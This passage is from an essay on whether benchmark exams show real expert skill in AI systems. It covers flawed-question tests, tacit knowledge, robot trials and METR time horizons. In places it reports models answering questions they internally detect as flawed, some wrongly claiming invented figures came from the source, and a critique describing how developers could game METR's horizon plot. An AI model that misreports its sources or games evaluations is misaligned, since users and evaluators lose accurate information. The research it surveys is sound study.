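The objection is therefore strongest for the simple questions of Humanity's First Exam, where the leaders are close to perfect. As the objection predicts, Astra had both the highest accuracy and the highest family score there. Agents are much further from perfect. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a test of 100 tasks modelled on what people delegate, such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. The best system, built on GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of them. At that level, we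 can't tell from accuracy alone whether the system fails the same tasks every time.

Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so that models will still be tested at levels where accuracy and reliability can differ. This is a fair prediction, but it matters less to an employer, whose work may not get harder. Higher accuracy may well bring enough reliability for routine tasks within a few years, but people call experts for the cases that are not routine.

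How much reliability a job requires also depends on who checks the work before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to a programmer who reads every change, but unfit to issue refunds on its own. Human trainees earn independence by doing well under supervision for years. A model's record goes out of date sooner. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence of reliability applies only to the configuration tested, and that a new model, a new tool or even revised instructions call for new tests. A hospital can rely on a surgeon's record from last year, but it has to retest an AI system if it has replaced the model since then.

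## Whether models notice badly posed questions and pose good ones

Rewording a question to test whether a model still finds the right answer assumes that there is one. At work, people often bring experts questions that have no good answer as they stand. The man with anaemia complained of tiredness, and his doctor had to work out that the real question was where he might be losing blood. In the exam version of his case, the examiner had already worked that out.

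Examiners put a lot of work into making questions answerable. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics testing platform MathArena, describes how its team gathered competition problems that the leading models of August 2025 had failed to solve. At a late stage they had 24, but closer checking showed that 12 of these were faulty. Once examiners remove the faulty questions, an exam cannot show whether a candidate would have noticed them.

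### Four kinds of bad question

Questions can be bad in different ways, and a good expert responds differently to each:

- Missing information: Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog, when the prescription is for 5 mg per kilogram. A vet would ask what the dog weighs.
- False premise: in Ai2's *XYBench*, a set of 8,115 questions based on misconceptions, someone asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes. A baker would explain that the cupcakes are still too warm.
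- Contradiction: a pupil asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8 cm. A teacher would point out that the two short sides are too short to meet.
- No known answer: a reader asks what Shakespeare was doing between 1585 and 1592. A historian would reply that hardly any records survive, and might describe the main theories.

To decline for lack of knowledge, a model has to judge what it knows. In these cases it has to judge the question.

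### The tests of 2025

Kirichenko and colleagues asked 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer. They made some of these by taking mathematics and science exam problems and deleting everything before the final question. A model passed if it avoided a definite answer, for instance by asking for details or pointing out the problem. Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did hardly better than ones with 8 billion.

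The 24% average drop in appropriate abstention that Ravikumar cites after reasoning training comes from this study. Both reasoning models did worse than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, and often made up the missing information. Raising one model's reasoning limit by up to eight times made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at spotting unanswerable ones, and sometimes worse. Like Ravikumar, Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the training rewards answers. That is plausible, but two pairs of models are little evidence for a general rule, and changing o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects.

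An expert usually does more than decline. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested whether models could ask for the one fact they needed. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left:

eggs left = eggs at first − 1

The right response is to ask how many eggs she had at first. The harder problems involved chains of logical rules about an imaginary person, or plans for moving blocks. The model chose its question from a list, which could also include the option "no question needed".

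OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in 91% of the school mathematics problems, 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. The logic and planning scores are well above chance, since random guessing would take about six tries on an average logic problem and 18 on a planning problem. But a simple search program, looking ten steps deep, got 99.8% on logic and 94% on planning.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models failed because they couldn't solve the underlying problem. They restored the missing fact, kept only the cases each model could then solve, and rescored its choice of question on those. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score rose from 47% to 54% in planning and stayed at 37% in logic. Finding the missing fact was therefore a separate difficulty from solving the problem. These models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from these scores.

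False premises are harder to spot when they look like plausible mathematics. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned problems from 2025 competitions into 504 false statements and asked ten models to prove them. One problem originally asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the altered version asked for a proof that the difference was 40, which is wrong. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked that each false statement was plausible.

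GPT-5 did best, but still offered proofs of 29% of the false statements. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered proofs of 38% and DeepSeek-V3.1 of 70%, though both had solved 48% of the original problems. An exam made up of the original problems would have shown no difference between Gemini and DeepSeek.

Knowledge helped models reject false statements, as the modest claim for exams predicts. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 22% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 48% when it could not. Across the ten models, those that solved more problems tended to accept fewer false ones (correlation −0.62). But every model accepted some false versions of problems it had solved.

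### Results from 2026

MathArena now runs a similar test at research level. Each month its team takes results from new mathematics papers, changes them so that they contradict the original, and tells models to try to prove them. A model gets full credit for calling the statement false or admitting that it has no proof, and half credit for quietly proving a corrected version. The table sets the scores beside those for proofs in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad:

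| Model | Olympiad proofs | False research statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The two scores rank these models in the same order, so the olympiad score gives some indication of how a model handles false statements. But it doesn't reliably predict how often the model will be fooled, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were three points apart on the olympiad and 34 points apart on the false statements. GPT-5.5's score also shows that models can improve quickly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

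The order changed in another test. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected problems written by mathematicians and students for a new benchmark. They rejected some because they contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer, and made 99 of these into a separate test. These problems are more natural than altered theorems, because their writers thought they were sound.

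No model identified the flaw in more than half of the flawed problems. GLM-5, a freely downloadable Chinese model, did best with 49%, although it solved only 10% of the hard, well-posed problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30% of those and caught 41% of the flaws. Larger models and longer reasoning improved scores on the well-posed problems, but Son and colleagues found no similar improvement on the flawed ones. They did not test people on the flawed problems, so we don't know how a working mathematician would score.

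Outside mathematics, some models have become much better at rejecting nonsense. BullshitBench asks 100 meaningless questions in the language of software, finance, law, medicine and physics. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time. Late that year, Anthropic's models began to object to more than 70% of them. Arena, which compared over 80 models, also found the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 series far ahead of all others. (Three AI models graded the answers, one of them a Claude model, and they agreed about 80% of the time.)

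Yet Claude Opus 4.6 came last in the table above. A false theorem is much harder to recognise than a nonsense question, and the instruction to prove it may also have discouraged objections. A buyer who sees a model reject nonsense about finance cannot infer that it would reject a false statement in mathematics.

The 2025 finding that problem-solving scores are a weak guide to how well a model notices badly posed questions still holds. The claim that reasoning training damages this skill has held up less well as a general rule, because GPT-5.5 got its score at its highest reasoning setting. More reasoning does not reliably help, but it need not hurt if developers also train models to object to bad questions.

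### Failing to notice and failing to object

A model that offers to prove a false theorem may just be doing what the user asked. Developers train models to be helpful and follow instructions, so a model can detect that a question is flawed and answer it anyway.

There is good evidence that models sometimes notice a badly posed question and answer it anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question, then gave a definite answer. Instructions describing when to decline made both ordinary and reasoning models decline more often, with little increase in needless refusals. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal sign that a problem cannot be solved, but fail to act on it. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check each statement before proving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's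 rate of false proofs fell by 34 points. In most of the improved answers, the model solved the intended problem without mentioning the mistake, so a user might not have learned that the statement was false.

Some cases lie in between. *QEDBench* (2026), a study of how well AI systems grade university-level proofs, quotes an expert on one model's attempt to prove a false statement in algebra. According to the expert, the model had done all the work needed to disprove the statement but did not notice, and still asserted that it was true.

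A model's response can also depend on what the user puts in place of a missing fact. One problem in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) asks for a total in dollars but gives no price. When the prompt added that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model replied that the total could not be determined. When the prompt instead added an invented price of $3, the model multiplied it by 14 and answered $42. This is not clearly a mistake, because people often ask what would follow from an assumption. But in another part of the study, some models wrongly stated that an invented figure came from the source text.

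Telling a model to object to bad questions does not help if it can't tell them from good ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) instructed a small Llama model to challenge false premises. The model challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of the premises in sound questions. It even denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. The paper then used a detector trained on the model's internal activity to decide when to give the instruction, and the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound ones. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about which premises were false, which the model had not used on its own.

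To separate the two failures, researchers can give a model the same statements under different instructions. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports an experiment that comes close. The team took 56 false statements and the 56 true ones behind them, and asked three models whether each was true or false. Suppose that a model can really judge a share k of the statements and guesses on the rest, perhaps with a preference for "true". Any such preference raises its score on the true statements by as much as it lowers its score on the false ones, so

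share of true statements right + share of false statements right = 1 + k

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this gives 0.813 + 0.607 = 1.42, or k = 42%. The last column of the table shows how the same models scored on the false statements when the prompt told them to try to prove each one:

| Model | Right on true statements | Right on false statements | Estimated share it could judge | Score when told to prove |
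|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.3% | 60.7% | 42% | 13.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 63.4% | 49.1% | 12% | 12.1% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 52.7% | 41.1% | None | 7.1% |

On this estimate, Gemini could recognise about 42% of the false statements but objected to no more than a third of those when told to prove them, so it failed largely by not objecting. GLM 5.1 and Step 3.5 Flash mostly could not tell which statements were false, so encouraging them to object would have achieved little. The estimate is rough because there were few statements, the two tests used different scoring, and asking a model directly whether a statement is true may make it think harder about the answer.

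A fuller test would include missing information and contradictions as well as false statements, and would pair every flawed question with a sound one, so that a model could not do well by objecting to everything. Each model would see the questions under three instructions:

1. Answer the question, with no hint that anything might be wrong.
2. Answer the question, or explain why it cannot be answered.
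3. Decide only whether the question is sound.

A low score on the third would show that the model fails to notice badly posed questions. A high score on the third and a low one on the first would show that it notices them but doesn't object, and the second would show whether permission to object is enough to change that. Experts should take the test too, since a graduate student asked by a professor to prove a theorem may also spend a week trying before doubting it.

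The distinction between a habit and a lack of knowledge matters to developers because a habit should be easier to change. It matters less to people who rely on the answer. For example, a patient is in the same danger whether a pharmacist misses a tenfold overdose or notices it and dispenses it as prescribed.

### Choosing what to ask

Experts also pose their own questions, which means choosing one worth answering and narrowing it until someone can answer it. "Does sleep help people learn?" is too vague to test. A psychologist might ask instead whether students who learn a list of words in the evening remember more of them 12 hours later than students who learn it in the morning. That version leaves out most of what makes the subject interesting, and part of an expert's skill is judging whether it leaves out too much.

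Someone who poses a problem also has to abandon it if it turns out to be unsound. Petrov and colleagues asked models to invent a theorem, secretly replaced the reply with a false theorem, and then asked for a proof. The models tried to prove the false theorem up to 15.6 percentage points more often than when the user had supplied it. Models that work alone for long periods would regularly need to abandon unsound problems of their own.

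Mathematicians do not always state a problem as they intend it. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested models on randomly chosen conjectures and found some counterexamples so simple that the models had probably read the conjecture differently from the people who proposed it. One was a ring of five points joined by five lines. Such a counterexample can be correct without answering the question the proposers meant to ask. An expert would report that the conjecture fails as written, then work out what the proposers probably meant and try to settle that.

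MathArena does not test whether models can come up with good conjectures, and few other benchmarks do, because nobody can mark a new question against an answer key. The most careful evidence concerns ideas for research on language models. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 49 researchers write up one idea each and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose ideas on the same topics. They put all the proposals into a similar style, and 79 researchers scored them without knowing which came from the system. The reviewers rated the system's ideas as more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the researchers' ideas, and perhaps slightly less feasible. The system relied on generating many ideas, and only about 200 of the 4,000 it generated on a topic were distinct. The researchers may not have submitted their best ideas, since on average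 they placed their submissions at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

The system's ideas lost their lead over the human ideas once researchers had tried them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned ideas from both sources to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the system's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and on many measures the human ideas then scored higher.

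Reviewers in the first study judged written ideas without seeing what they led to, much as examiners judge written answers. Their scores had little criterion validity, because the ideas they favoured did not do better in practice. The expert reviewers failed as well as the model, and committees that award research grants from written proposals may make the same mistake. The studies covered one field and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced, so they don't show how good a current model's ideas are. Repeating the second study would take more than 4,000 hours of researchers' time. AI agents could now run many of the experiments, but people would still have to judge whether the questions had been worth asking.

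## Whether written tests can reach tacit and hands-on skill

Research ideas that seem good in writing may fail in practice, and most professions have a similar gap between describing the work and doing it. The doctor who saw the tired man also had to press on his abdomen and judge whether what she felt was normal, which she could hardly have learned from a textbook. A written exam may not measure such skill at all, or may measure only the part that people can put into words.

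### Knowing how and knowing that

Someone can know that a moving bicycle stays up and still not know how to ride one. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this distinction between knowing that and knowing how famous in 1949. He argued against the idea that people act skilfully by first considering a rule and then applying it. Considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly, and if doing it well meant considering another rule first, nobody would ever act. Ryle therefore held that knowing how comes logically before knowing that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*.

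The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reports that most philosophers since Ryle have accepted that know-how and knowledge of facts are largely independent. A minority, the intellectualists, hold that knowing how to do something is just knowing the right facts about it. But even Ryle thought that someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge not only in tying one, but also in criticising a pupil's clumsy movements or working out which mistake produced a bad knot. Examiners can set tasks like the last two in writing, so a written test can reach some know-how even if Ryle was right.

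The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people recognise a friend's face at once, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend in a crowd. The Dreyfus brothers made much the same point about expert pilots.

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied scientists at work since the early 1970s, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in a 2010 book:

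- Relational: people could put this knowledge into words but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that anyone needs it.
- Somatic: this knowledge is in the body, like balancing on a bicycle. A scientist might describe the balancing completely, but a learner could not ride by following the description.
- Collective: this knowledge belongs to a group, like knowing how to cycle in a particular city's traffic, where riders and drivers guess each other's intentions. Newcomers pick it up by taking part.

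In a review of the book, Taber explains that Collins sees individuals as parasites, living off collective knowledge that no single person owns.

### The laser that would not work

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British laboratories learned to build a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. Anyone who had already built one could make the simple version in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or phoned one with a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked there.

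Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it", but never enough for anyone else to do it. But the builders themselves often did not know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the example of the wire between a large capacitor and the laser's top electrode. The wire had to be short because a long one resists sudden changes in current too strongly. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which left the wire too long, and their lasers would not work.

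Written instructions could also be too exact. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A second laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. But a British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Most of this was relational knowledge, since a sentence about the length of the wire would have saved people months. Anyone can now read that sentence in the interview, and a language model can learn it there. By 1974 there was also an article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although one American laboratory started by phoning its authors to check the measurements. The study is good evidence that important knowledge can go unwritten for years, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is impossible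 to write down.

Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality of sapphire, a candidate material for the mirrors in gravitational-wave detectors. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2000) blamed the delay partly on missing tacit knowledge. A Nature editorial, *A little knowledge* (2014), called the importance of such knowledge "moot".

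### Talking like a physicist

From the mid-1990s, Collins spent about ten years among the physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, going to nearly all their conferences and talking physics over meals. By his own account in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he still could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. He had gained what he calls interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field. The physicists also had contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work.

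He tested his fluency by answering seven technical questions alongside a real gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins. Seven could not tell, and two picked the wrong man. (Two wrong guesses don't show that he was more convincing than the physicist, since two people tossing coins would both be wrong a quarter of the time.)

In 2015 he repeated the test with eight questions, more participants and marks out of 32:

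| Who answered | Average mark from gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Physicists from nearby fields | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and well above physicists from other fields. The social scientists gave everyone about the same mark, so the value of a written test of this kind depends on who marks it. Collins also found that one of his answers relied on an explanation the field had dropped during the previous decade, when he had spent less time with the physicists.

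These tests were small, Collins organised them himself and was their only subject, and the 2015 questions required explanations rather than worked calculations. Even so, they show that a person can give expert-level answers without being able to do the work. Matching experts on such questions is therefore weak evidence of contributory expertise, even in people. Unlike Collins, language models can do the calculations, and in mathematics they have contributed results of their own.

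This kind of fluency is also more than bluffing. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, point out that peer reviewers and specialist journalists rely on it. A model with only interactional expertise could still give useful advice, as long as nobody relied on it to run the laboratory.

### Whether text can carry tacit knowledge

Collins argued in 1974 that some knowledge can never be fully written down, using algebra as an example. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, and on Tuesday as on Monday. The pupil also has to know that *x* can stand for different numbers in different problems, and that a capital *X* may mean something else. Nobody can finish this list, and even a very long one would not tell the pupil how to use *x* in a new problem. Collins concluded that all knowledge depends partly on rules that "may be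 impossible to formulate in principle".

Yet language models use *x* correctly, although nobody gave them the list. They learned the pattern from examples, much as pupils do. Collins's argument shows that stated rules cannot capture the whole skill, but it leaves open whether examples, including written ones, can teach it.

Robotics provides some support for this opposing view. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer says he had expected tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to need force sensors. But robots learned them from video of people steering a robot through the task hundreds of times, without anyone having to write down how hard to press. Text, unlike these demonstrations, contains far fewer examples of pressing than of algebra. A model's ability to acquire a tacit skill may therefore depend mostly on whether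 its training data show the skill in use.

Collins had long doubted that AI was close to human abilities. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) reviews a book in which Collins made that case against deep learning, the method behind today's models. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) accept that language models have achieved startling things, which they credit to the models being far more embedded in human society than earlier AI. But they object that models learn from what people write, while scientists at the frontier decide what to believe largely by talking within small, closed groups.

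For example, they describe how gravitational-wave physicists chose not to follow up a critical paper by a physics professor. The paper was competently written, with clear figures and equations, but the physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style reminded them of work by cranks. Someone who had only the paper would have found it much harder to know that specialists would ignore it.

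Collins and Thorne also discuss a deliberately trivial version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing between doors. ChatGPT failed it in 2023, but within about a year language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to people writing about the failure in the meantime, or to developers correcting it by hand, and not to better reasoning. They invented another version, which models answered very differently from people, and predicted that models would soon match people's answers on that one too.

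New text may well explain models' success on a famous puzzle, but it explains much less about how they have since solved open mathematical problems. Collins and Thorne accept that machines can contribute to sciences whose methods are so settled that research consists of solving set puzzles, and they might put much of mathematics in that group. They also say only that models "cannot or do not currently access" experts' conversations. If a research group recorded its meetings and gave a model the transcripts, that would remove part of the obstacle, though the model would need new transcripts regularly to avoid going out of date as Collins did.

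### From written troubleshooting to the laboratory

In a written troubleshooting test, a candidate reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and says what to change. Finding the fault takes know-how in Ryle's sense. But the examiner has already picked out the signs of trouble, as in the exam version of the tired man's case, and picking them out is often the hard part at the bench.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models have outscored specialists on written biology tests that include troubleshooting. To see whether such models help in a real laboratory, the researchers ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked on a series of tasks without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the ordinary internet, and the other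 half could also use the leading models of mid-2025.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the group with models got through, which suggests a modest benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of what they needed was easier to show than to describe. Over the weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them increasingly thought models would have helped.

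The result also depended on the novices' questions and manual skill, so it does not measure the models' own skill. No group could consult a human specialist in writing, and a specialist might not have done much better than the models, given how often the laser builders needed a visit. Not all of the models' failures involved tacit knowledge, since in one task they often recommended the wrong materials, an error in knowledge that people can put into words. Stronger models have since replaced them, and this trial does not show how much more those would help.

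### Lacking a body and lacking a skill

A pianist who loses her arms can no longer play, but philosophers generally agree that she still knows how. A language model that cannot load a dishwasher might likewise know how and lack only a body, or it might not know how. Researchers can test this by giving the model a body, ideally one that another controller has already used to load a dishwasher.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes such a test in simulation. Models controlled a humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice sessions, then ten attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, so a body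 was all it had lacked for these tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and a dish ended up in the dishwasher rack in only five of 90 attempts. Astra succeeded about half the time on the six tasks that remain after excluding the laundry and its three perfect scores.

The models could keep only the notes and programs they wrote during practice, so they carried whatever they learned there into the test as text. A person could not learn the piano from text alone, because people cannot carry out hundreds of exact instructions about the angles of their joints. A machine can follow such instructions, so some knowledge that is somatic in people need not be tacit in a machine.

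The simulated hands could still have caused the failures with laundry. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes another simulated contest, which allows a fairer comparison because programs built specially for robots did the same tasks. Four leading language models beat these programs at following instructions and understanding space. But all four did worse than the best specialised program at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, so they evidently lacked skill there. In one case, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to hold it by the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model had lacked a fact that fits in a sentence, and it could act on that fact as soon as someone supplied it.

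Results also depend on how a model is connected to its robot. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained to move the robot. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper but paused for seconds before each movement. That is too slow for most work. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes such delays to the models' slow thinking and to internet speeds, so a model may produce the right movement too late.

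AI systems' physical skill is improving fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, each repeated 30 times, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no AI model had managed in that test before. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among all robot controllers, but reports that most tasks with real robots remain unsolved. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 did a set of tasks with a robot dog about 20 times faster than the quickest human team, in a comparison that included no robotics experts. An earlier Claude model could not do those tasks alone less than a year before.

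The most direct comparison of written and physical performance concerns judgement rather than dexterity. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but did much worse with the robot, often because they misunderstood what was around them. Claude Haiku 5.5, controlling the robot, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The robot was able to carry the knife and the models knew in writing how to behave, but they lacked the ability to recognise the situation when nobody had described it for them.

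## Whether exam success extends to projects lasting days

Much professional work is done entirely on a computer but takes several days. Suppose a charity asks someone to move 20 years of donor records into a new database by Friday. On Monday she plans the work and decides to treat two records with the same address as one donor. On Wednesday she finds that this rule has merged the records of married couples, so she identifies the affected records and separates them. By Friday 300 records still have no match, and she has to judge whether the charity can accept that.

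An exam could ask how to find duplicate records. It wouldn't show whether she can plan a week's work, remember on Wednesday what she decided on Monday, undo the damage and know when to stop. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that AI agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge that each step required. (METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems.)

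Small error rates add up over a long project. If an agent gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, it completes the job without an error only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it finishes with no unrepaired errors 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% of the time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR estimates it from a set of software tasks:

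1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure instead.
2. Each AI system attempts the tasks without help, usually several times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

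If p is the chance of success, the curve is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(human time)

where a is higher for more capable systems and b sets how quickly success falls off. Each time the tasks get twice as long, the odds of success fall by the same factor. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the right-hand side is zero. It doesn't measure how long the AI system works, which may be much less.

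### Horizons at higher success rates

A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model fails about half of all two-hour tasks, which few employers would accept. A simple model, which the philosopher Toby Ord applied to METR's results in 2025, estimates how much shorter the tasks must be for a system to succeed more often. It assumes that the system runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, counted in human time. Then

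chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

and the longest task that the system completes with probability q is

horizon at q = 50% horizon × (log q ÷ log 0.5)

For 80% success, the factor is 0.223 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 0.32. The last column of the table applies the model to a system with a 50% horizon of one working week:

| Success required | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task if the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
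|---|---|---|
| 50% | All of it | 40 hours |
| 80% | About a third | 13 hours |
| 90% | About 15% | 6 hours |
| 99% | About one seventieth | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | About one seven-hundredth | 3.5 minutes |

Measured horizons at 80% have been even shorter than the model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, compared with the model's prediction of 44 minutes at 80%. METR's February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, compared with a prediction of more than four and a half hours.

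One reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a system attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure would be only about 60% if each attempt were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human. A system therefore fails some short tasks nearly every time, which lowers its 80% horizon, but reliably completes some long ones.

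The model also fails for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that length made little difference to how hard these tasks were for AI systems. If the failure rate per minute were constant, a system that completed 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 21% of 30-minute ones. In the model, every mistake is final, but a good worker recovers from many of them, as the woman with the donor records did.

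A set of 228 tasks of all lengths is too small to measure a 99% horizon well, so figures for very high success rates are extrapolations. For GPT-5, the constant-failure model gives about two minutes at 99%, while the type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two published figures, gives about 30 seconds.

### How much the estimates depend on the method

Critics object that a model's horizon can depend on just a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only six samples between two and four hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise a model's horizon by training it for such contests. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31.

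In March, METR (2026) wrote that the results were becoming more sensitive to statistical choices as models completed more of the tasks. Correcting one error in the analysis had lowered the estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

In October, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the data on the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR had assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the curve from the data. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks somewhat better. The reanalysis also showed that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The change in method mainly affects results for systems from the time of GPT-4, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems.

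However, the longest of these tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could change beyond that. They also assume, without testing it, that the tasks represent real work. They cite other research in which the time a task takes people poorly predicted AI success, on video tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant ones.

The estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. Such an error hardly affects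 the doubling time because it multiplies every horizon by about the same amount. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave harder tasks to better engineers, the doubling time could change too, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

### METR's update of November 2026

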